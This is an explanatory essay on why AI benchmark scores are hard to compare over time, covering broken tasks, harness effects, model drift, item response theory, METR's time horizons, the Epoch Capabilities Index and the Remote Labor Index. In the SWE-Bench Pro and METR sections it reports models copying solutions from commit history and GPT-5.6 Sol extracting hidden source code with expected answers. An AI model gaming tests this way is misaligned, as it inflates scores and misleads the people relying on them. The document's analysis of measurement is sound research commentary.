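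Later events make the strategic explanation look even weaker. OpenAI had recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that AI agents under human supervision had found 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent) and that experienced engineers had found 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name another benchmark.

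Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4 percent of all the tasks, and the agents in only 4.1 percent. The two reviews disagreed most about this kind of fault, which inflates scores.

Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding systems in June. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied the solution from the project's commit history, the record of past changes to the code, instead of working it out. This affects the score in the same way as contamination, although the answer was in the test environment and not in the training data. When Artificial Analysis replaced the test, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points on the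 index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73, although no model had changed.

### How the FrontierMath correction broke its series

Epoch AI kept FrontierMath's problems unpublished, which should limit contamination but did not prevent errors in the problems themselves. On 11 May 2026, Epoch reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a second version on 12 June. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in the three lower tiers, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4, the hardest. In total, Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems (42 percent), leaving 295 in the lower tiers and 43 in Tier 4.

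Correcting an answer key tends to raise scores, because correct answers are no longer marked wrong. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board and that the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. This suggests that an old ranking can remain broadly valid despite many errors in the test, but the old percentages can't be compared with the new ones. A chart joining May's scores to July's would therefore have a series break in June. Epoch kept the first version available separately and ran a selection of notable older models on the second, so readers can compare models within one version. Without such re-runs, researchers would have to link the two versions statistically.

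The size of a correction can sometimes show whether a rise is real. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on Tier 4, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 88 percent on the second version. If the older score comes from the first version, Opus 4.5 solved at most four of the 50 problems. At best, it would keep those four and also solve all 12 corrected problems, scoring 16 of 43, or 37 percent, on the second version. Fable 5 would still be about 50 points ahead, so errors in the old problems can't explain the whole gap.

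### The same model in two harnesses

Even when a test's tasks are sound, the same model can get very different scores depending on the software testers use to run it. When OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified, it noted that GPT-4's results on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier set, ranged from 2.7 to 28.3 percent for this reason.

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 percent in a Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context during long tasks.

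Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The 62.7 percent is the one to compare with other models, and the foundation treats it that way. The 99.9 percent measures what Astra can do with its developer's own tools. If a chart showed an older model's Standard score followed by Astra's 99.9 percent, 37 points of the apparent progress would come from the harness.

If testers keep the same harness for years, it may hold back newer models, for example by cutting off a long attempt that a 2026 model could have finished but a 2024 model could not. When the budget allows, it is better to run the old and the new model in both the old and the new harness. Testers can then compare the models within each harness and measure the effect of changing the harness separately.

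One recent benchmark tries to meet all the conditions from the start of this section. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. To pass, a model has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The benchmark therefore needs no answer key, which avoids most of the errors that come with one. Every model gets one attempt at each problem, with the same budget of $300 and 72 hours (Epoch AI, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement in later models.

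When the benchmark appeared, no training data could contain the solutions, but people and AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems. Epoch AI therefore compares the date of each solution with the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data end. As of 29 October 2026, the latest cutoff among the models it had tested was June, before any of the problems were solved. Once companies release models trained on data from this autumn, a high score on those 17 problems will be much weaker evidence of ability.

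### When the name stays the same and the model changes

Researchers can also ask the same product the same questions on two dates to find out whether the company has changed it without changing its name.

The best-known example is a 2023 comparison by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. According to *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime and composite numbers fell from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June, while GPT-3.5 improved.

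This result doesn't prove that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics, though many people took it that way. There are only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 51 percent. So would calling almost every number composite, if half of the numbers were prime. A small change in the way GPT-4 answered, such as no longer working through the division first, could therefore have caused a large fall in the score. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour had changed within three months, which matters to anyone who had built a product on it, but weaker evidence about what the model was capable of.

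More recent tests have also found changes, of very different sizes. The same study that tested Gemini on twelve mathematics tasks in late 2025 also tested Coteach, a tool for teachers that runs on Anthropic's Claude. Coteach classified nine of the twelve tasks correctly in October and six of them seven weeks later. Four answers went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right. If these five changes were random, a split at least this uneven would appear in three out of eight such comparisons, so the drop could easily be chance. The company behind Coteach publishes no version information, so the researchers could not check whether it had changed the model.

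They then added eight worked examples to the prompt. Coteach's score returned to nine out of twelve, and Gemini's rose from seven to eight. Twelve tasks are too few to measure well how much the examples help, but the result shows why a repeated test needs the exact wording of the old prompt. A tester who added the examples between the two dates would have recorded no change in Coteach.

Testing a model on two dates is rarely enough to tell a real change from ordinary variation in its answers. Metaxa and Engler's project tests models weekly, so the quiet weeks show how much the answers vary when nothing has happened. Besides the rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion, the project picked up a possible rise in GPT-4.1's refusals on content related to Israel in August 2025. Such changes may not come from the company. If the product searches the web, the pages it finds may have changed. Since 2024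 several chatbots have also remembered earlier conversations with a user, so a tester who always uses the same personal account may partly be measuring the effect of previous tests. Using a fresh account with the memory feature off, or the programming interface, avoids this problem.

### What is lost when a company retires a model

A repeated study can test both an alias, to see what the product's users get that day, and a dated version, as a fixed point of comparison. If the dated version's score is the same as before, the researchers can attribute a difference in the alias's score to a change the company made.

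OpenAI's launch post for SWE-bench Verified lists gpt-4o-2024-05-13 as the model that scored 33.2 percent, so later testers know exactly which version to run. But they can run it only while OpenAI still offers it, and OpenAI already no longer offers the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5.

Retiring a model does the most damage when a test turns out to be faulty. Epoch AI could extend its corrected FrontierMath series backwards only by running older models on the new problems, which is impossible for a model that Epoch can no longer access. That model will never have a score on the corrected version. A change of harness raises the same problem, since running the old and the new model in both harnesses requires access to the old one.

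Saved answers partly solve this problem. If Epoch has a retired model's answer and the only mistake was in the answer key, it can regrade the answer without the model. Testers who kept a model's proposed code fixes can run them against corrected tests. Saved answers don't help when the wording of a task has changed, or when the question is whether the model would have done better with more time. But storing them costs very little, and they may be impossible to recreate once the model is retired.

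### How much of a rise to believe

When a score on a fixed test goes up, the most useful check is to compare the size of the rise with the share of tasks that may be faulty. On SWE-bench Verified, models could have gained the 6 points before February 2026 entirely on faulty tasks, by remembering solutions or correctly guessing unstated requirements. The rise is therefore not evidence of progress, although models may well have improved during those months in ways the test could no longer measure.

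The rise on SWE-Bench Pro was much larger, at 57 points, and the stricter of the two reviews found 34.1 percent of its tasks broken. Even if every broken task had gone from fail to pass, the other 22.9 points must have come from sound tasks. That means the newer model solved about 167 more of the 482 sound tasks, a rise of at least 35 points on that part of the test. Copying from the commit history may explain some of this rise, since it works on sound tasks too, so the real improvement could be smaller. Even so, coding models very likely improved a great deal in those eight months.

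A genuine rise in a score can also reflect a narrower skill than the test's name suggests. The people who screened the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified estimated that only 45 would take an experienced developer more than an hour, so a model could fail all 45 and still score 91 percent. The rise from 33.2 to 80.9 percent is good evidence that newer models are far better at small, documented repairs in well-known Python projects, but poor evidence about projects that take a developer a week. Tests built from paid freelance work, such as the Remote Labor Index, are a better guide to those.

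Ganhotra (2026) recommends in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks where one exists. The second score is the most valuable of these for comparing models over time, because a rise that appears in both scores can't come from the known faults. For SWE-bench Verified, the cleaner subset would be the 418 tasks that remain after removing the 82 the engineers rejected. That subset is provisional, since the 2026 audit rechecked only 56 of the 418.

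## Comparing scores when the test itself changes

Removing faulty tasks can extend a benchmark's life, but testers eventually have to replace it when it becomes too easy for the best models, and the new test has its own scale. In 2020, GPT-3 led the field on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 43.9 percent. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 led on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam with 44.7 percent (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Gemini 3.1 is clearly the more capable model, but the scores don't show by how much.

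To draw one trend across two tests, researchers need some tasks that appear in both or some models that took both. Exam boards have the same problem when each year's candidates take a different exam, and many of the statistical methods AI researchers use for it come from educational testing.

### Linking two tests

The standard method is item response theory, which estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question on a single scale. In its simplest form, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

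P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73 percent of the time if its ability is one unit higher, and 88 percent if it is two units higher. The scale has no natural zero, so only differences between values on it are meaningful.

Suppose a test from 2025 and a test from 2026 have ten tasks each and share three of them. An old model took the first test and a new model took the second, each with a hundred attempts per task, and both averaged 50 percent. The raw scores show no progress, but the two models scored differently on the shared tasks.

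| Shared task | Old model's success rate | Old model's ability − difficulty | New model's success rate | New model's ability − difficulty | Gap between the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | −0.5 | 83% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| B | 27% | −1.0 | 71% | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| C | 18% | −1.5 | 62% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The "ability − difficulty" columns show ln(p / (1 − p)), the formula solved for that difference, where p is the success rate. Task A is equally difficult in both tests, so subtracting one model's value from the other's cancels the difficulty and leaves the gap in ability. The average gap is 2.0 units.

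This also lets us compare models on tasks that the tests don't share. Suppose the new model solves one of the 2026 tasks 27 percent of the time. That task is one unit above the new model's ability and therefore three units above the old model's, so we can estimate, without running the old model, that it would solve the task about 5 percent of the time.

Three shared tasks link the scores only weakly, though. If the solution to task C had leaked into the new model's training data and the model solved it 98 percent of the time, the gap on that task would be 5.4 and the average would rise to 3.1. With twenty shared tasks, one leak would change the average much less and be easier to spot, because the gaps should all be roughly equal. The formula also assumes that the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model, which is a strong assumption when one model is good at mathematics and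 the other at programming.

Testers can instead link the tests through a shared model by running the old model on the whole 2026 test, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. That works only while the old model is available. Linking through shared tasks requires only the old model's saved results, but testers have to keep those tasks secret for as long as the series lasts.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts tasks on a common scale by how long they take human experts. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at a task. Because the scale doesn't depend on any model or benchmark, a task written in 2026 can be compared with one written in 2024 even if the tests share no items, as long as the times are accurate.

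METR bases the length of a task on how long people take to finish it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of results, it hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable human time and uses an estimate.

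Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, it fits a curve of success against task length for each model. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March post about its modelling choices:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted for each model. This is the item response formula again, with ln h as the ability, ln t as the difficulty, and β setting how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. But here the difficulty comes from timing people instead of from the models' results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

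When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 50 percent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These imply a β of about 0.58. The fitted curve gives Opus 4.5 an 88 percent chance on a ten-minute task and a 43 percent chance on an eight-hour one. Because the slope is so gentle, a small change in the curve can move the 50 percent point by hours.

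Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours measures how much human labour a task takes, not how long the model can work alone. A January note published by METR (2026), written by one of the main researchers on the original paper, lists this confusion among the common misreadings. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't equal five hours of an employee's ordinary work, because the people METR timed knew nothing about the project beforehand and were closer to new hires than to someone who had worked on the code for years.

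### From the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1

On 29 January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original set of tasks with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. Because METR also ran five models on the old tasks in Inspect, the effects of the new tasks and the new software can be separated.

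| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, Vivaria | 289 | 110 to 1,268 |
| Original tasks, Inspect | 270 | 106 to 1,258 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, Inspect | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The new harness lowered the estimate by 19 minutes, and the new tasks raised it by 50. Both changes are much smaller than the intervals, so neither is good evidence of a real effect on this model. The clearest gain is in precision, as the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the original tasks to 2.3 times on the new ones.

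Other models' scores moved much further. GPT-5 rose 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes, and a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Because METR publishes its data, anyone could check this by comparing the models only on tasks that METR did not change. There should be 102 of these (170 − 15 − 53), enough for a decent link between the two suites.

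METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the original suite. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

Five weeks later the numbers changed again, although METR had not changed the tasks or rerun any models. The fitting software had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses the 50 percent line further out, which made its horizon too long. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March, and recent models' 50 percent horizons fell by up to 20 percent. Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes could therefore have fallen to as low as 256, which is below its score on the original suite, though that score contained the same mistake.

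METR recalculated the whole series, so its own chart has no break. But a researcher who copied the 320-minute score in February and compared it with a newer model's score from April would have created a series break, making the newer model look up to a fifth weaker than it should.

### Three windows, three doubling times

The horizon is best known for its doubling time, the number of days it takes the best models' horizon to double. METR's January post gives different doubling times depending on the tasks and the year the data start.

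| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year on 1.1 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | about 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | about 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 17 times |

The top row for Time Horizon 1.1 mixes old and new scores, because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and reused their earlier scores. All the figures predate the March correction.

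The doubling time gets shorter the later the window starts, so growth has probably sped up since 2019. At a constant rate, every window would give roughly the same doubling time. But a later window contains fewer models, so each one has more influence on the line. The choice of window matters a lot for forecasts. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a doubling time of 197 days gives a horizon of about 19 hours a year later, or half a working week. A doubling time of 89 days gives about 92 hours, more than two working weeks.

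The long window averages in the years before reasoning models, and using the short one means assuming that the recent pace will last. Neither window is correct, so a researcher should report both or choose the window before seeing the results.

Such estimates can also change quickly as new models arrive. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that time horizons on cybersecurity tasks were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that they were doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Two models then exceeded the faster trend, and the institute could not tell whether they marked a new trend or an isolated jump.

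The human times may also be wrong, but this seems to affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Doubling every human time would double every model's horizon and leave the growth rate unchanged, but an error that depends on task length could change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had hired stronger people for harder tasks. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the growth would probably be understated.

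Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a more serious problem with the scale. He used item response theory to estimate how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

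This matters for the 89-day figure because some of the rapid growth since 2024 may come from the scale. On the new tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is six doublings, and between two and three of them fall in the easy stretch below 30 minutes. The scale can't explain all of the growth, which continued beyond that stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025 to Opus 4.5's 320 nine months later, the horizon doubled about every 113 days. This rate is based on only two models, but it is still much faster than the long-run trend.

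### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. None of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 takes people longer than 30 hours. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the rest are estimates. Within weeks of releasing the suite, METR (2026) described it in a progress report as nearly saturated.

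Saturation pushes the best scores together on an ordinary benchmark but spreads them out on METR's test, because nothing constrains the curve at the long end. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed its estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The March correction lowered the estimate to 12 hours, and METR's post from that month shows how much other defensible choices would change it.

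| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 12 h |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has never published | 7 h 11 min |

The second row is odd because better results on short tasks shorten the model's horizon. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so occasional failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and the horizon shorter. The fall in the last row comes mostly from a handful of published machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of work.

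Most of METR's alternatives lower the horizons of recent models, so the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 may look too high. But ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages the times, raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Opus 4.6's horizon was probably between several hours and a few days.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Fixing this requires longer tasks, which are expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, by Lee's calculation, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it.

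A model's behaviour during the test can matter even more than the length of the tasks. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon under three rules.

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
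|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Left out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| As successes | more than 270 h | not given |

All three rows use the same model, tasks and attempts. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most when measuring a strong model, so it isn't a neutral compromise.

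Of the three rules, only the standard one is consistent with the earlier scores in a series, but it makes the horizon depend partly on how often a model cheats. Under this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol scores slightly below Opus 4.6. That isn't evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is less able, since it might have solved some of the tasks it tried to cheat on if it had worked honestly.

METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research, which they describe in the rest of the title as getting harder to measure. The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays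 a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

The longer tasks should make it possible to measure strong models again. But they also change the test, as happened in January, so scores from the November suite belong on the same trend line as earlier scores only if older models have been tested on the new tasks too.

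### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR can put all its models on one scale because it runs its own test. Epoch AI has to work with scores on dozens of benchmarks, and no model has been tested on all of them. Its index, the ECI, applies item response theory to whole benchmarks. It assigns each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Epoch AI fits all these values together to reproduce the known scores as closely as possible.

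Two models that have never taken the same test can still get comparable scores if other models connect them. Suppose an old model took benchmark A, a new one took benchmark B, and a model released between them took both. The middle model's results connect the other two. But each connection adds error, and if the middle model was trained on the questions in A, the estimated gap between the old and new models will be wrong.

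The formula does not fix the scale's zero or unit, so Epoch AI chooses them, with GPT-5 at 150. Gringras and Salahshoor, who used the index to measure the lag in published research, note that the scale was calibrated on about 165 models. They illustrate its units with the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 142.0, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 149.9. The same two models have time horizons of 60 and 320 minutes on METR's suite, so in this case a gain of about eight points corresponded to a roughly fivefold increase in time horizon.

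Equal steps on the index multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, so an index score of 150 is not 50 percent better than a score of 100. For example, if one step raises a model's benchmark score from 20 to 50 percent, it quadruples the odds of success from 0.25 to 1. A second equal step raises the score to 80 percent, and a third to only 94 percent. Raw percentages therefore make progress seem to slow near the top even when it is steady on the index.

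Because the software estimates everything together, a model's index can change years after anyone last tested it. Suppose an old model's index depends mainly on its good score on one benchmark, and forty new results suggest that the benchmark is easier than it seemed. The old score is then weaker evidence of ability, so the model's index falls. The index also uses GPT-5 as a reference point, fixed at 150. If better data raised GPT-5's ability relative to the other models, it would stay at 150 and the others would all appear to drop. These revisions usually improve the estimates, but comparing an old model's score from last year's table with a new model's score from this year's confuses the revisions with real progress. It is safer to take all the values from one edition and record its date.

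Adding models can also change a conclusion about speed. Anthropic measures its own progress with a similar index of benchmark results, and it reported in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. In November 2026, METR put the factor at 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that it had included models Anthropic had not yet released. The interval around METR's estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, includes the earlier figure, so the two don't conflict. Still, the difference comes from the list of models, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report.

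### What one number leaves out

The basic item response formula gives each model a single ability. Two models with the same score may therefore have different strengths, one in mathematics and the other in programming. The score would tell a company little about which model to choose for writing code. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, but the time horizons differed. It expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

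Even within a single test, how much a model appears to have improved can depend on the success rate used to measure it. Opus 4.5 set a record with its 50 percent horizon, but The Decoder pointed out that its 80 percent horizon was about the same as that of older models. It would be a big advance for someone who wants a model to attempt hard problems and can discard the failures, but almost no advance for someone who needs it to be right four times out of five.

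Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is a more basic problem than uneven abilities. To establish that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall, researchers need a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does on a thermometer. He thinks no measure of AI ability has this property, and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes supports this view. The argument is strong against claims that progress has doubled or halved, but much weaker against claims about which of two models is better, because stretching a scale doesn't change their order. A claim of acceleration is therefore more convincing when the acceleration appears on several scales built in different ways.

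A more practical objection is that the tests contain only tasks a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the time horizons that forecasters infer from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He concludes that extrapolations from ECI scores greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete in practice. OpenAI's real horizon at 80 percent success also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

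Some of this gap was to be expected, because METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work and that models do worse on messier ones. Naam also compares two instruments that share neither tasks nor scoring, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The difference in growth matters more to his argument, because the trend would hold if the gap were constant but not if it were widening. Five months at one company is too short a period to settle whether it is widening.

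### Tests that add fresh questions on a schedule

Some benchmarks limit contamination by regularly adding new questions, which makes them harder to memorise than a fixed set. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records the date of each one, so testers can score a model only on problems published after its training data ended. LiveBench covers a wider range of subjects, including mathematics, reasoning and language, and takes some of its material from recent competitions and publications. Its maintainers add and replace questions in dated releases.

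Benchmarks that add new problems over time don't keep a constant level of difficulty. Suppose one model scores 60 percent on contest problems from the second half of 2025, and a later model scores 60 percent on problems from the summer of 2026. The later model may be no better, or it may be better and the summer's contests harder. We can't tell which from the two scores. Comparing the models on all the problems together doesn't solve this, because the later model could have seen the 2025 problems in training.

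The fairest solution is to run both models on the summer problems, which neither has seen. Each new release of the test then requires running the older models again. A leaderboard that re-scores all its models on each release gives a sound ranking for that release, but a chart connecting the top scores from successive releases mixes changes in the models with changes in the questions.

Thousands of people attempt contest problems, and some contest sites use the results to calculate a difficulty rating for each problem. Testers could use these ratings as METR uses human times, to compare problems from different years even when the tests have no problems in common. They would have to assume that the contestants hadn't changed, which is less safe now that some of them may be getting help from AI.

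Maintainers can also keep a small set of secret questions in every release. If 30 of 300 questions stay the same, they link each release to the next, as the three shared tasks did in the example above, and the other 270 can be new. The secret questions can still leak, because companies see them whenever someone tests their model through a commercial interface. Replacing a third of them at each release would limit the damage from a leak and still leave 20 in common between one release and the next. LiveCodeBench can't easily keep secret questions, since contest problems are public from the day of the contest.

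## Paid work done by AI and graded by people

The tests described so far mostly contain tasks that a computer can mark, but much paid work can't be marked this way. For example, a script can't determine whether a client would accept a logo or a floor plan. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks fail to predict automation because testers choose clean, self-contained tasks that they can run quickly and automatically. The essay's example is GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic job tasks. GPT-5.2 matched the human experts soon after the benchmark's release, yet AI's effect on the economy remained small. The essay proposes regularly testing AI on tasks that people really do at work.

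In the essay, an Epoch employee describes trying this on three of his own tasks. For one, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article for the newsletter, gave it about forty comments over two rounds, and then decided he would rather rewrite the piece from scratch. A less demanding editor might have published it, so the result depends on his standards as well as on the model, and will change if his standards do. Larger studies use many graders, which evens out individual taste, but their results still depend on the standards the graders share.

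### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from real freelance projects. The team came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of review and some additions from other sources, they had 240 projects, including 3D models, architectural plans, animated videos and games. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

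Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the work, and a professional's finished deliverable. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and graders mark its work as failing, as good as the professional's, or better. Work fails if a reasonable client would reject it or if it meets the brief less well than the professional's. Three graders assess each deliverable, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

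Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They switched to an overall judgment, and their graders agreed 94.4 percent of the time. Almost every deliverable failed, though, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two graders who each passed one deliverable in 40 at random would agree 95 percent of the time.

The team's own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every deliverable that passed, and two of them regraded 50 randomly chosen rejected deliverables and found none that the graders had wrongly failed. However, a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8 percent. If that many rejected deliverables had been acceptable, the best score at release would have been about 8 percent instead of 2.5 percent.

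The automation rate covers only some kinds of freelance work. The researchers excluded work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, which is probably harder for AI. They also excluded content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would have provided little information.

### From 6 projects to 38

Manus was the best agent at the release in October 2025, with 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the record then rose to 15.8 percent in under eight months.

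| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 (arithmetic) | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Manus's own agent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | Claude Code with extra tools, $50 per project |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Claude Code with extra tools, $150 per project |

Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals for these rates. With 240 projects, the range due to chance alone is about 1 to 5 percent for the first score and 12 to 21 percent for the last. The overall rise is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but the increase from 6 projects to 10 could easily be.

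Early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1 percent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the graders could assess only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. That score corresponds to 35 passes out of 218. The later figure fits 38 passes out of 240, so three of the remaining 22 projects probably passed.

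Fable 5 still led the leaderboard on 23 July 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out after that, so the July score of 15.8 percent probably understates the frontier in November. Benchmark catalogues also fall behind. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* entry still put current scores in the low single digits after the record had passed 15 percent.

### New models in a new setup

The test setup changed as well as the models. In October, most agents ran in one of two general-purpose harnesses with a limit of $30 per project, and the average deliverable cost $2.34. For the newest three models, the Center for AI Safety used the companies' own coding agents and added the ability to operate graphical programs. Each agent had a computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a graphics processor when it needed one. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding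 client would and sent it back for revision until it accepted the work or the budget ran out.

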